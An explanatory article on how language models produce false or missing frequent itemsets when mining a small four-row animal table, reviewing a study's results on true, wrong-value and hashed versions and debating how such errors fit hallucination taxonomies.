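# Fabricated itemsets and records when language models work from tables

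## What is the model asked to do, and what can go wrong?

People often paste a table into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask for information from it, such as the rows that meet some condition or the values that tend to occur together. Sometimes the answer contains entries that are not in the table or that break a condition the user stated. These errors are easy to see in frequent itemset extraction, a small task in which the user supplies a table and a number, and the model must list every combination of values that occurs together in at least that many rows. If the table has only a few rows, anyone can check the answer by hand.

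### How a table reaches a language model

The system behind such a chatbot is a large language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The text the user types is the prompt, and the answer continues it. This cycle doesn't include a separate step in which a program counts rows. Unless the model can call such a program, it has to do any counting inside the network or in the text it writes while working towards an answer.

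A prompt is one-dimensional, so a two-dimensional table is usually serialized, or written out as a string of text in a format such as HTML, Markdown, JSON or comma-separated values. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (Wu, Ritter and Xu, 2025), a survey, reports that serialization often loses structural information and that the way it is done affects results. Changing the order of the input, or leaving out the marks that separate its parts, has cut performance on table tasks by up to 20%. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 models, using inputs made up of a system prompt with general instructions, the serialized table and the user's question. The model receives all three as one sequence of tokens.

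Comma-separated values (CSV) has about the least structure of these formats. Commas separate columns and line breaks separate rows, and *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) lists minimal structure as the format's weakness. If the sixth entry in a line is "false", the only way to tell what is false is to match the entry's position to the sixth name in the header line.

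### What "hallucination" means

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in more than one way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models became more capable, the meaning widened to fluent text that is factually wrong. Jurafsky and Martin use roughly this last sense, emphasizing invented people and facts.

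In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) discuss plausible but incorrect statements and mention a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is close to the itemset task. They asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which can be answered from the prompt alone. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and other models went as high as 7.

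Liu and colleagues propose a definition that covers all these uses. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which is whatever determines what is true for the task. It may be the real world, a database or a document. The evaluator also specifies which part of it the model can see and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in that reference world. For itemset extraction, the reference world is the table. The model sees all of it, and the table overrides general knowledge, so if the table listed a rabbit with six legs, an answer with six-legged rabbits would be correct.

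### Items, itemsets and support

The worked example throughout is a table of four animals from Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, a paper on how the wording of a prompt affects language models. The three researchers, at the Prague University of Economics and Business, modelled it on a well-known zoo dataset but kept it small enough for a person to handle. Here it is with the values spelled out:

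| Name | Legs | Diet | Blood | Hair | Eggs | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 4 legs | herbivore | warm blood | body hair | no eggs | breastfeeding |
| human | 2 legs | omnivore | warm blood | body hair | no eggs | breastfeeding |
| fox | 4 legs | omnivore | warm blood | body hair | no eggs | breastfeeding |
| platypus | 4 legs | carnivore | warm blood | body hair | lays eggs | breastfeeding |

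In the original CSV, the last four columns of the rabbit's row contain "hot", "yes", "false" and "indeed". The breastfeeding column uses "indeed" instead of "yes" because the researchers made sure that no value appears in more than one column. Otherwise, an answer containing "yes" could have meant either column.

An item is one value in the table, such as "omnivore", and this table has 14 different items. An itemset is a set of items, such as {4 legs, warm blood}. Order and repetition do not matter. An itemset's length is the number of items in it.

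The support of an itemset is the number of rows that contain all of its items. With T for the collection of rows, t for a single row treated as a set of values, and X for an itemset:

σ(X) = |{t ∈ T : X ⊆ t}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Dividing by the number of rows N gives support as a share, s(X) = σ(X)/N. The itemset {4 legs, warm blood} occurs in the rabbit, fox and platypus rows, so its support is 3, or 75%. The user chooses a support threshold θ, and an itemset is frequent if σ(X) ≥ θ.

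The "at least" can be misread. Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato (2025), in *ALICE and the Caterpillar*, define frequent itemsets with ≥, as do Chadimová and colleagues, but the textbook chapter *Association Analysis* has "greater than" in one sentence and ≥ in its formal definition and its algorithm. The prompt for the animal table asks for "minimal support equal to 2", which a careless reader could take to mean exactly 2. On the intended reading, the table has 47 frequent itemsets, 24 with a support of exactly 2 and 23 with more. Reading the threshold as "more than 2" or "exactly 2" would therefore leave out valid itemsets but would not add false ones.

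Analysts usually want frequent itemsets so they can derive association rules, which are statements of the form "rows with A tend to have B". The standard measure of a rule's reliability is its confidence, σ(A ∪ B)/σ(A). Three animals have four legs and two of those lay no eggs, so the rule {4 legs} → {no eggs} has a confidence of 2/3. Shops run the same calculation on purchases, with each basket as a row, to find products that customers buy together. If the list wrongly includes an itemset, analysts may derive an invalid rule from it.

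### Finding all of them

Fourteen items can form 16,383 non-empty itemsets, far too many to check by hand. There is a shortcut, because adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support. Any row that contains {omnivore, warm blood, no eggs} also contains {omnivore, warm blood}, so the shorter itemset occurs at least as often. This is why every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent, a rule known as the Apriori principle. It also means that if an itemset falls below the threshold, so does every larger itemset that contains it.

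*Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) presented the Apriori algorithm, which uses the fact that every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent. The algorithm counts single items and discards the infrequent ones. It then combines the remaining items into pairs and counts those, builds triples only from the frequent pairs, and continues one length at a time until it can build no larger sets.

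With a threshold of 2, eight of the 14 items in the animal table are infrequent because they occur only once: the four names, 2 legs, herbivore, carnivore and lays eggs. The six frequent items are 4 legs, omnivore, warm blood, body hair, no eggs and breastfeeding. They make 15 pairs, all frequent except {4 legs, omnivore}, which occurs only in the fox row. The algorithm can then drop every larger candidate that contains both of those items, and all the remaining candidates are frequent.

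| Length | Candidates counted | Frequent itemsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 47 |

The two itemsets of length 5 consist of warm blood, body hair, no eggs and breastfeeding, plus either 4 legs or omnivore. There are none of length 6, since one would have to include both 4 legs and omnivore. The 47 itemsets are the reference answer, the complete correct solution to compare a model's output with. Chadimová and colleagues computed their reference answer with Apriori. They told the models not to use a programming language and asked for itemsets of one length at a time, so each prompt corresponds to one part of the reference answer.

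### The ways an answer can be wrong

An itemset belongs on the list only if at least two rows contain all of its items. Any listed itemset that is not in the reference answer is a false itemset, but a model can produce one in quite different ways.

Suppose a model returns {feathers}, but no cell of the table contains that word. This is an absent item, and any itemset that includes it is also false. A simple text search reveals the error.

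{2 legs, carnivore} is harder to spot because both items are in the table. But they never appear in the same row, because the human is the only animal in the table with two legs and the platypus is the only carnivore. This is an unobserved combination, with a support of 0. It does describe a hawk, so a reader who judged the answer by general knowledge would have no reason to object.

{4 legs, omnivore} does occur, but only in the fox row, so it is a below-threshold itemset. The model either miscounted the rows or failed to apply the user's condition, and the output alone doesn't show which. When the threshold is 2, a below-threshold itemset always appears in exactly one row.

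The 14 items form 91 possible pairs. Of these, 14 are frequent, 44 occur in only one row, which is below the threshold, and 33 never occur. (Eleven of the 33 can't occur because they combine two values of the same column, such as 2 legs and 4 legs.) A program that picked wrong pairs at random from the table's own items would therefore pick a below-threshold pair 57% of the time (44 of 77). So a large share of below-threshold pairs among a model's errors is not, by itself, a sign that the model has particular trouble with thresholds.

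Some itemsets are correct about the table but do not meet the request. If the user asked for itemsets of length 3, {4 legs, warm blood} does not belong in the answer, even though it is frequent. The prompt also requires each itemset to be a Python set of strings, without column names or round brackets, so writing "legs count: 4" instead of "4" breaks the instruction even if it describes the animals correctly. The scorer can choose a strict string comparison, which would reject the entry, or a lenient one, which would strip the column name and accept it. Python does not allow an ordinary set inside another, so the scorer has to treat the requested output as text either way.

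The remaining error is omission, where the model fails to return a frequent itemset, such as {omnivore, no eggs}, which the human and the fox share. Checking each returned itemset against the table does not reveal omissions, so a reader needs the full reference answer to find them.

Identifying a false itemset is easier than deciding whether to class it as an invented fact, a misread table or a disobeyed instruction.

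### Precision and recall

Two measures summarize how good a list is. Precision is the share of returned itemsets that are correct, and recall is the share of correct itemsets that the model returned. If TP (true positives) is the number of correct itemsets in the output and FP (false positives) the number of false ones, then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (number of itemsets in the reference answer)

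Suppose a user asks for frequent itemsets of length 2 and a model returns five pairs: {4 legs, warm blood}, {warm blood, body hair}, {omnivore, no eggs}, {4 legs, omnivore} and {2 legs, carnivore}. The first three are frequent and the other two are not, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The reference answer has 14 pairs, so the model omitted 11 and recall is 3/14, or about 21%.

Precision or recall alone can be misleading. A model that returned all 91 possible pairs would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 15%, while one that returned a single correct pair would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 7%. Precision also counts all false itemsets equally. In the example, the pair that appears in one row lowers precision as much as the pair that appears in none.

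Because itemsets overlap, one mistake can produce many false itemsets. Suppose a model wrongly counts {4 legs, omnivore} as occurring in two rows, then reasons correctly from that count. At length 2 it returns 15 pairs, one of them false, for a precision of 93%. At length 5 it returns six itemsets, four of them false, and precision drops to 33%. Over the five lengths, this one miscount yields 15 false itemsets. Omissions multiply too. A model that missed one of the two omnivores would lose 16 of the 47 frequent itemsets. The number of false itemsets is therefore a poor guide to how many separate mistakes a model made, and comparing counts between lengths is risky.

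### Why use such a small task?

Existing algorithms find frequent itemsets in four rows faster than a language model and without error, so nobody needs a model for this. The task is useful for research because the correct answer is fully known. To check a biography for hallucinations, someone has to break it into claims, find sources for each and decide what to do when the sources disagree or don't cover a claim. Here the claims are already separate, and a short program can compute the support of each one from the prompt. The program can also easily sort false itemsets by whether they contain an absent item, have a support of 0 or have a support of 1.

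Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this approach in *HalluWorld*. They argue that many existing benchmarks depend on human annotators or on fixed reference answers that models may eventually memorize. Their own benchmark uses grid-based games, chess positions and recorded computer sessions, where software has access to the true state and can label each answer automatically. Exact labels let them separate failures that a single score would combine. In the grid games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went wrong on 0.4% of questions about things directly in view, but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what an action would do.

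Each value in the animal table belongs to only one column, so a researcher can also change the words without changing the counting problem. Consistently replacing each value with another gives 47 frequent itemsets that correspond one to one with the old ones. Chadimová and colleagues used this to test whether familiar associations, such as the one between "fox" and "carnivore", make a model's answers depart from the rows it was given.

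## What happened when models searched a small table for frequent itemsets?

Chadimová and colleagues built the animal table to test hashing, their term for a way of rewording prompts. The itemset task was their second test of the method, after a short puzzle in prose.

### From a puzzle to a table

Hashing replaces each word that might mislead a model with its own meaningless identifier. In the researchers' example, "Adam is an artist. Adam has a dog" becomes "Adam is CFD67J. Adam has B2H90". An older technique, masking, replaces every hidden word with the same blank, so later text can't refer back to a particular word. With hashing, CFD67J means the same thing wherever it appears, so a model can still reason about it.

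The puzzle was a variant of the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used to study errors in human judgement. It describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in a café, then asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The second option can't be more likely, because every artist who likes to read is also an artist. Of 80 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, 61 chose the second option. The other 19, all from Gemini, chose neither.

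When the researchers hashed the description, the number of correct answers rose from none to 13 out of 40 with one wording and 14 out of 40 with another. One of the wordings kept neutral labels next to the codes, such as "a property describing their hair". GPT-4 was right all ten times with the labels but only once without them, while Gemini was never right with the labels and right all ten times without them. Llama 2 was wrong every time.

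The rule the models broke, P(A ∩ B) ≤ P(A), is also why adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support. The researchers suspected that models judge the woman by how well she resembles a familiar type, and that the same habit might distort how they count rows. If so, replacing the words with codes should help.

### Three versions of the table

The researchers wrote the table in three versions. One has the true values. In the wrong version, they kept the animals' names and the column headings but consistently swapped every other value for a different one, so that rabbits have six legs and humans have four. In the hashed version, they replaced everything with six-character codes, including the names and headings. Here is the fox's row in each:

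| Version | Row |
|---|---|
| True | fox, 4, omnivore, hot, yes, false, indeed |
| Wrong | fox, 6, herbivore, cold, no, true, negative |
| Hashed | 0BEA8D, B0FAAD, A6463C, D11884, 269963, ADC8A2, 999999 |

The counting problem is the same in every version of the table. For example, the pair {4, omnivore}, which falls below the threshold, becomes {6, herbivore} in the wrong version and {B0FAAD, A6463C} in the hashed one.

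The researchers ran each of the five prompts, one per itemset length, five times, each time in a new chat. This gave 25 answers per version and 75 per model. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o with its default settings and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They set Llama's temperature to 0.2, a low value that makes repeated answers more alike, and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which also limited how much counting the model could write out. They banned programming languages so that the models would work by hand, as a person would.

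The five prompts have 47 correct itemsets between them, so the paper's total for each version, over five repetitions, is 235. Lengths 1 to 5 account for 30, 70, 80, 45 and 10 of these. Almost two thirds are of length 2 or 3, while a model that failed every prompt at length 5 would miss only 4% of the correct itemsets.

### Hashing raised recall

Both models found the most correct itemsets in the hashed table:

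| Model | True | Wrong | Hashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213 (91%) | 212 (90%) | 225 (96%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 194 (83%) | 201 (86%) | 230 (98%) |

Llama improved far more than GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on the true and wrong tables but better on the hashed one, where it missed only five itemsets in 25 answers.

Hashing also helped when the researchers turned the artist puzzle into a one-row CSV table and gave it to five models. Correct answers rose from 11 to 32 out of 50, although Gemini stayed at zero and Mistral's Mixtral stayed at seven out of ten. The expanded version of the paper added two lines to the hashed prompt about how the codes might be related, and the total fell to 14. The benefit evidently depends on details of wording that a user would have trouble predicting.

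### It did not reliably reduce false itemsets

Chadimová and colleagues sorted the 25 answers for each table by whether they contained false itemsets, omissions, both or neither:

| Model and table | Neither | False itemsets only | Omissions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, true | 14 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, wrong | 13 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, hashed | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, true | 7 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
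| Llama, wrong | 5 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama, hashed | 5 | 18 | 0 | 2 |

(For GPT-4o, the paper prints totals across the three tables of 15 answers with false itemsets only and 13 with omissions only. The correct sums are 16 and 12.)

GPT-4o returned at least one false itemset in 5 of its 25 answers on the true table, 10 on the wrong table and 6 on the hashed table. The researchers describe its number of false itemsets as similar across the three tables. Hashing may have undone the damage from the wrong values, but GPT-4o did no better with hashed values than with the true ones.

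Llama gave 8 answers with a false itemset on the true table, 14 on the wrong one and 20 on the hashed one. The first version of the paper also gives the total number of false itemsets, which rose from 30 to 47 to 72. Precision therefore fell from 87% to 81% to 76%. Answers with false itemsets contained between three and four of them on average on each table, so the total rose because more answers went wrong.

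Llama returned longer lists when it worked with codes, giving 302 itemsets for the hashed table and 224 for the true one. Of the 78 extra itemsets, 36 were correct and 42 were false. On the true table, its faulty answers either left out correct itemsets or included false ones, never both. On the hashed table, 18 of its 20 faulty answers contained every correct itemset plus some false ones.

Llama's F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, was 85% for the true table and 86% for the hashed one, so hashing barely changed it. Whether the longer list from the hashed table is better depends on how it is used. A user with a program to remove false itemsets would prefer it, though the same program could have produced the correct list from the start. Someone who copies the answer straight into a report is worse off with the hashed prompt.

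The expanded paper is inconsistent about whether hashing helps. According to its discussion of limitations, hashing did not lower the number of hallucinations, but the discussion of results says it may improve precision in some models. Llama's precision fell, and GPT-4o's figures show no improvement over the true table.

### Did the wrong values confuse the models?

The researchers expected the wrong table to hurt performance badly, because it contradicts what models have learned about animals. But GPT-4o found only one fewer correct itemset than on the true table (212 instead of 213), and Llama found seven more. The researchers concluded that models can find frequent itemsets in small tables "with surprising reliability", even when the values contradict common sense.

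But the wrong table is a weak test of that, because a model could list all 47 frequent itemsets without writing anything that contradicts its general knowledge. The paper's example of a combination that contradicts common knowledge, {rabbits, six legs}, occurs in one row and so isn't frequent. No frequent itemset contains an animal's name, since each name appears only once. Without the names, the frequent values fit real animals. Six legs, cold blood, no hair, eggs and no breastfeeding describe an insect, and with "herbivore" in place of six legs they fit a tortoise.

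With the wrong values, the number of answers containing false itemsets doubled for GPT-4o and rose from 8 to 14 for Llama. This is some evidence that familiar associations interfere with the task, though neither increase is large enough to rule out chance with only 25 answers per table.

The comparison between the true and hashed tables has a different weakness, because hashing changed more than the meaning of the values. The codes are all the same length and similar in type, whereas the true table mixes numbers, nouns and words such as "yes" and "indeed". Hashing also replaced the column headings with codes. The study doesn't include a version with ordinary headings and meaningless values, which would have shown whether the headings mattered.

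### Models that reason before answering

For the expanded paper, the researchers gave the true and wrong tables to two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These were OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking. The paper reports the number of correct and false itemsets for both, so precision and recall follow directly. Llama's figures are included for comparison:

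| Model and table | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, true | 220 | 9 | 96% | 94% |
| o3-mini, wrong | 217 | 18 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, true | 143 | 18 | 89% | 61% |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, wrong | 189 | 20 | 90% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, true | 194 | 30 | 87% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, wrong | 201 | 47 | 81% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hashed | 230 | 72 | 76% | 98% |

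o3-mini did well on both measures, but it still returned false itemsets for a table of four rows, and twice as many with the wrong values as with the true ones. It found only seven more correct itemsets than GPT-4o on the true table and five more on the wrong one.

Gemini's main problem was omission: it missed 92 of the 235 itemsets in the true table and, oddly, only half as many in the wrong table. The paper doesn't break these figures down by length. Since a blank answer at length 3 loses 16 itemsets, as few as six bad answers could account for all 92. Gemini solved the artist puzzle ten times out of ten in both prose and table form, so its reasoning was not poor in general. o3-mini solved it six times out of ten in prose and three out of ten in the table. Success on the puzzle is therefore a poor guide to success on itemsets, even though both involve the same rule about combinations.

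The researchers conclude that hashing worked better than reasoning on the itemset task. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o found 225 correct itemsets with the hashed table and o3-mini found 220 with the true one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other comparison is between Gemini and Llama, which come from different companies, because the researchers had not run a non-reasoning version of Gemini on itemsets. The researchers acknowledge that both comparisons leave out false itemsets. Llama returned 72 of these with the hashed table, four times as many as Gemini with the true one. Neither reasoning model received the hashed table, so it is unknown whether hashing and reasoning would work well together.

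### How firm are the differences?

Chadimová and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether hashing had raised recall. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if the version of the table made no difference, and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance. For GPT-4o, the first version of the paper reports p-values of 0.028 for hashed against true and 0.019 for hashed against wrong. The expanded version reports 0.043 and 0.030 for the same counts, which matches the test with a continuity correction, an adjustment that makes it stricter. All four are below the usual limit of 0.05. For Llama, both p-values are below 0.00001.

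The expanded paper also reports effect sizes as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was about 0.1 for GPT-4o, which the researchers call small, and 0.21 to 0.25 for Llama, which they call medium.

These p-values are too low because the test treats the 235 itemsets as independent. The itemsets come from only 25 answers, and those in the same answer tend to be found or missed together. For example, a model that overlooks one of the two omnivores while listing triples misses six itemsets. Two such answers would account for the entire gap of 12 itemsets between GPT-4o's results on the true and hashed tables.

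Counting whole answers is safer, although it ignores how much each one left out. GPT-4o omitted something in 7 of 25 answers on the true table and 4 of 25 on the hashed table. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.50, so the difference could easily be chance. Llama's answers with omissions fell from 10 to 2, with a p-value of about 0.02. The paper has no significance test for false itemsets, but Llama's answers containing them rose from 8 to 20, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The evidence that hashing made Llama return false itemsets more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved recall in either model.

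Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the 25 answers are five repeats of five prompts, and at Llama's low temperature a mistake in one repeat is likely to recur in the next.

### The prompt and the size of the table

The phrase "minimal support equal to 2" could have lowered the models' recall. Reading it as "more than 2" would give 115 of the 235 itemsets, and reading it as "exactly 2" would give 120. Every model found at least 143, so none can have followed either reading throughout. These misreadings may still have caused errors in individual answers, especially at length 5, where no itemset has a support of more than 2.

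The formatting example in the prompt is a more likely source of trouble. The example, {{"item 1"},{"item 2"}}, shows two itemsets of one item each, and the researchers used it unchanged even when they asked for pairs or triples.

All the results come from one arrangement of four rows, with one threshold, one set of wrong values and one set of codes. The researchers chose a small table partly because the full zoo dataset was too long for some models' prompts at the time, and they say it is unclear how their findings would carry over to larger data. In this table, miscounting one row is enough to lift an itemset over the threshold. A larger table would require more counting, but with a threshold of 200 in 1,000 rows, the same mistake would matter only for itemsets right at the threshold.

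The researchers also did not give the prompts to people, so there is no human error rate for comparison. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates should not be taken as those of current systems.

### Which kinds of false itemset were they?

The researchers counted an itemset as a hallucination if it was missing from Apriori's output. In the expanded paper, they explain that this includes both itemsets that don't exist in the data and itemsets that fall below the threshold. They classify the errors as factual fabrication and, in some cases, instruction inconsistency, but don't report how many there were of each kind.

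Anyone could do that count for the two original models. In the description of their public repository, Chadimová and colleagues list 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model, table version and repetition. They also list the three tables, the Apriori results and the Python script they used to compare the answers. A short program could look up the support of every false itemset in the transcripts. The researchers' own script detects matches, duplicates, missing itemsets and hallucinations, and the description doesn't mention dividing the hallucinations further.

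It doesn't explain how the researchers scored itemsets of the wrong length either. Suppose a model that should list triples also returns the pair {4, hot}, which is frequent. The pair counts as a hallucination if the script compares the answer only with the correct triples, but as correct if the script uses the whole reference answer. Because the example in the prompt was misleading, this scoring choice may have affected more than a few answers.

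One repeated miscount could explain most of Llama's false itemsets on the true and hashed tables. Mistaking {4, omnivore} for a frequent pair leads to 15 false itemsets, spread over the four answers for lengths 2 to 5. If Llama made this mistake in two of the five repetitions, it would return 30 false itemsets in 8 answers, which is exactly what it returned for the true table. If it made the mistake with the matching codes in all five, it would return 75 in 20 answers, and it returned 72 in 20 for the hashed table. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same totals, so the match may be a coincidence, and checking would require the transcripts. If this miscount is the cause, nearly all of Llama's false itemsets on those two tables described the fox accurately but appeared in one row too few to count as frequent.

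## Is an unsupported itemset a fabricated fact, a misread table or a broken instruction?

Chadimová and colleagues classify their false itemsets in a single sentence, as factual fabrication and in some cases also as instruction inconsistency. Both terms come from a taxonomy that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, drew up for chatbots. (Other papers date the survey 2023, when it first appeared, or 2025, when a journal printed it.)

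The label affects what a reader would do about the errors, but not the error counts, which include false itemsets of every type. An outside source might expose a made-up fact, but it won't help if the model has misread the table, so someone has to recount the rows.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Older research on translation and summarization sorted hallucinations by how they relate to a source text. Huang and colleagues reorganized the subject because chatbots often answer questions without any source text, and most of their errors concern facts. In a factuality hallucination, the output conflicts with real-world facts or can't be checked against them. In a faithfulness hallucination, it departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. The survey lists five types:

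| Family | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Real-world information refutes the output | Thomas Edison invented the telephone |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | Nobody can verify the output against established real-world knowledge | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The output departs from what the user asked for | The user wants "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish, and the model answers the question |
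| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The output departs from information the user supplied | A summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, but the passage puts it in the Great Lakes region |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The output contradicts itself | The model correctly reaches 2x = 8, then concludes that x = 3 |

Huang and colleagues divide the factuality types further. A contradiction may involve the wrong entity, as in the claim that Edison invented the telephone, or a wrong relation between real entities, as in the claim that he invented the light bulb, which he only improved. Fabrication includes statements about things that don't exist and overclaims, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognized as the start of the green architecture movement. Instruction inconsistency covers only unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so refusing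 a dangerous request doesn't count as hallucination.

The examples don't separate the types as cleanly as the definitions do. The passage about the Nile is true, so the summary contradicts the facts as well as the passage, and a fact-checker who never saw the passage could call it a factual contradiction. In practice, the survey's "unverifiable" type also seems to include invented claims, since the existence of the Parisian tiger is hardly an open question.

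### An itemset is easy to verify

Under the survey's definition, a fabricated fact is one that real-world knowledge can't confirm, but anyone can check an itemset by counting rows. Chadimová and colleagues make the same point in the sentence after their classification, describing the task as one "with clearly verifiable outputs".

They may have meant fabrication in a looser sense. Elsewhere in the paper they describe hallucination as "the invention of non-existent knowledge", and an itemset that isn't in the data clearly fits that description. The survey also leaves some room for this reading. One of its descriptions of fabrication covers statements that are "entirely non-existent" or can't be verified from "available sources", and a table in the prompt is an available source.

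Before choosing a label, we have to decide what claim a listed itemset represents. Liu and colleagues, in their proposal for a unified definition, call this step claim extraction and leave it to whoever designs the evaluation. Listing {omnivore} could mean that at least two rows of the table contain that word, that at least two of the four animals really are omnivores, or merely that omnivores exist. The prompt is only about the rows, so a listed itemset represents the claim that enough rows contain it, and the table the user supplied is the evidence for or against that claim.

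Context inconsistency is therefore the closest match among the five types, and Chadimová and colleagues don't mention it. Like the summary of the Nile passage, {4 legs, omnivore} is wrong because it doesn't agree with information the user supplied.

The match isn't perfect, because the passage about the Nile states where the river begins, but no cell of the animal table states that {4 legs, omnivore} has a support of 1. A model could read every cell correctly and still add up the rows wrongly, which looks more like bad arithmetic than unfaithful reading. None of the five types is meant for counting errors. Logical inconsistency applies only if the output contradicts itself, for example by saying that a pair occurs once and then listing it as frequent. But other researchers do treat wrong counts as conflicts with the input. Kalai and colleagues use a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as their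 example of an intrinsic hallucination, although the prompt doesn't state the number of Ds either.

### A table that contradicts biology

The two families are hard to tell apart with the true table because its values describe real animals, so an itemset that is wrong about the rows is usually wrong about the four animals too. The wrong-value table removes this overlap by listing all four mammals as cold-blooded, every animal except the human as six-legged, and only the platypus as an omnivore. For each item, the next table compares how many rows contain it with how many of the four animals have that trait in the true table.

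| Item returned | Rows in the wrong-value table | Real animals with the trait | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cold} | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| {6 legs} | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| {hot} | 0 | 4 | No |
| {4 legs} | 1 | 3 | No |
| {omnivore} | 1 | 2 | No |

{cold} is a correct answer even though no mammal on the list is cold-blooded. {hot} is true of all four animals, but the word appears nowhere in the table, so a model would be wrong if it returned {hot}. Factual fabrication can't be the right label for that error, because the answer would agree with established knowledge about the animals, but context inconsistency still fits.

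{cold} (cold blood) is one of six single items that are frequent in the wrong-value table. The others are 6 legs, herbivore, no body hair, lays eggs and no breastfeeding. In reality, each of the six is true of at most one of the four animals. Adding items to an itemset can't raise its support, so a judge who relied on biology would have to reject all 47 correct itemsets.

The hashed table creates a different difficulty, because real-world knowledge can't show whether D11884 goes with 269963. Under the test "unverifiable against real-world knowledge", Llama's correct itemsets from that table would fail along with the false ones. This matters because nearly half of Llama's false itemsets came from the hashed table.

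A judge who relies on general knowledge would also label the same miscount differently from table to table. {4 legs, omnivore} describes a real fox. Its counterpart in the wrong-value table is false of foxes but true of grasshoppers, and its counterpart in the hashed table is neither true nor false of anything outside the prompt. In all three cases the pair occurs in one row, although the user required two. Context inconsistency is a useful label because it stays the same when only the words change.

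### Could the table count as the world?

The original classification is reasonable if the animal table is the reference world of the task, because its rows are then the facts and a false itemset is a factual error. Liu and colleagues give an example in which whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on the choice of reference world. A user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies how models answer general questions might accept it as true.

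Liu and colleagues apply this approach in *HalluWorld*, where they ask models how many objects a simulated grid contains and score a wrong number as a hallucination. The scoring uses no facts from outside the simulation. Their definition paper gives another example, which closely resembles an absent item. An AI agent has to click "Submit" on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and it tries to click a Submit button that doesn't exist.

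So it makes sense to call a false itemset a factual error about the table. That still doesn't make it a fabrication, because the taxonomy also distinguishes fabrication from contradiction. The table is complete and everyone can see it, so it refutes every false itemset outright. With the table as the world, the three kinds of false itemset would fall under different headings:

- {feathers} introduces something that doesn't exist in this world, like the Parisian tiger, so "fabrication" is a fair description.
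- {2 legs, carnivore} joins two real items that never occur together. This resembles the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, which the survey classes as contradiction.
- {4 legs, omnivore} describes a real combination but overstates how often it occurs. Counting the rows refutes it, so it is also a contradiction.

The defence is therefore strongest for absent items. If most of Llama's false itemsets came from miscounting the fox's row, which is consistent with its totals, then few of them count as fabrications.

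The defence also erases Huang and colleagues' distinction between real-world facts and information the user supplied, because it treats the table as the world. Every context inconsistency, including the one in the summary of the Nile passage, would become a factual error about its own context. That is acceptable in Liu and colleagues' scheme, which has a single definition for all cases, but it doesn't work in a taxonomy whose main division is between the world and the prompt.

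### When a true statement is a hallucination

The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" fit the itemset task better, although researchers don't all define them the same way. Huang and colleagues say that an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the source, while an extrinsic one can't be verified from the source or from external knowledge. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that extrinsic content may be true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date that the reference text doesn't give.

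Every false itemset is intrinsic because it conflicts with the source. {feathers} might seem extrinsic, since the word isn't in the table, but by outputting it the model claims that at least two rows contain the word, and the table shows that none do.

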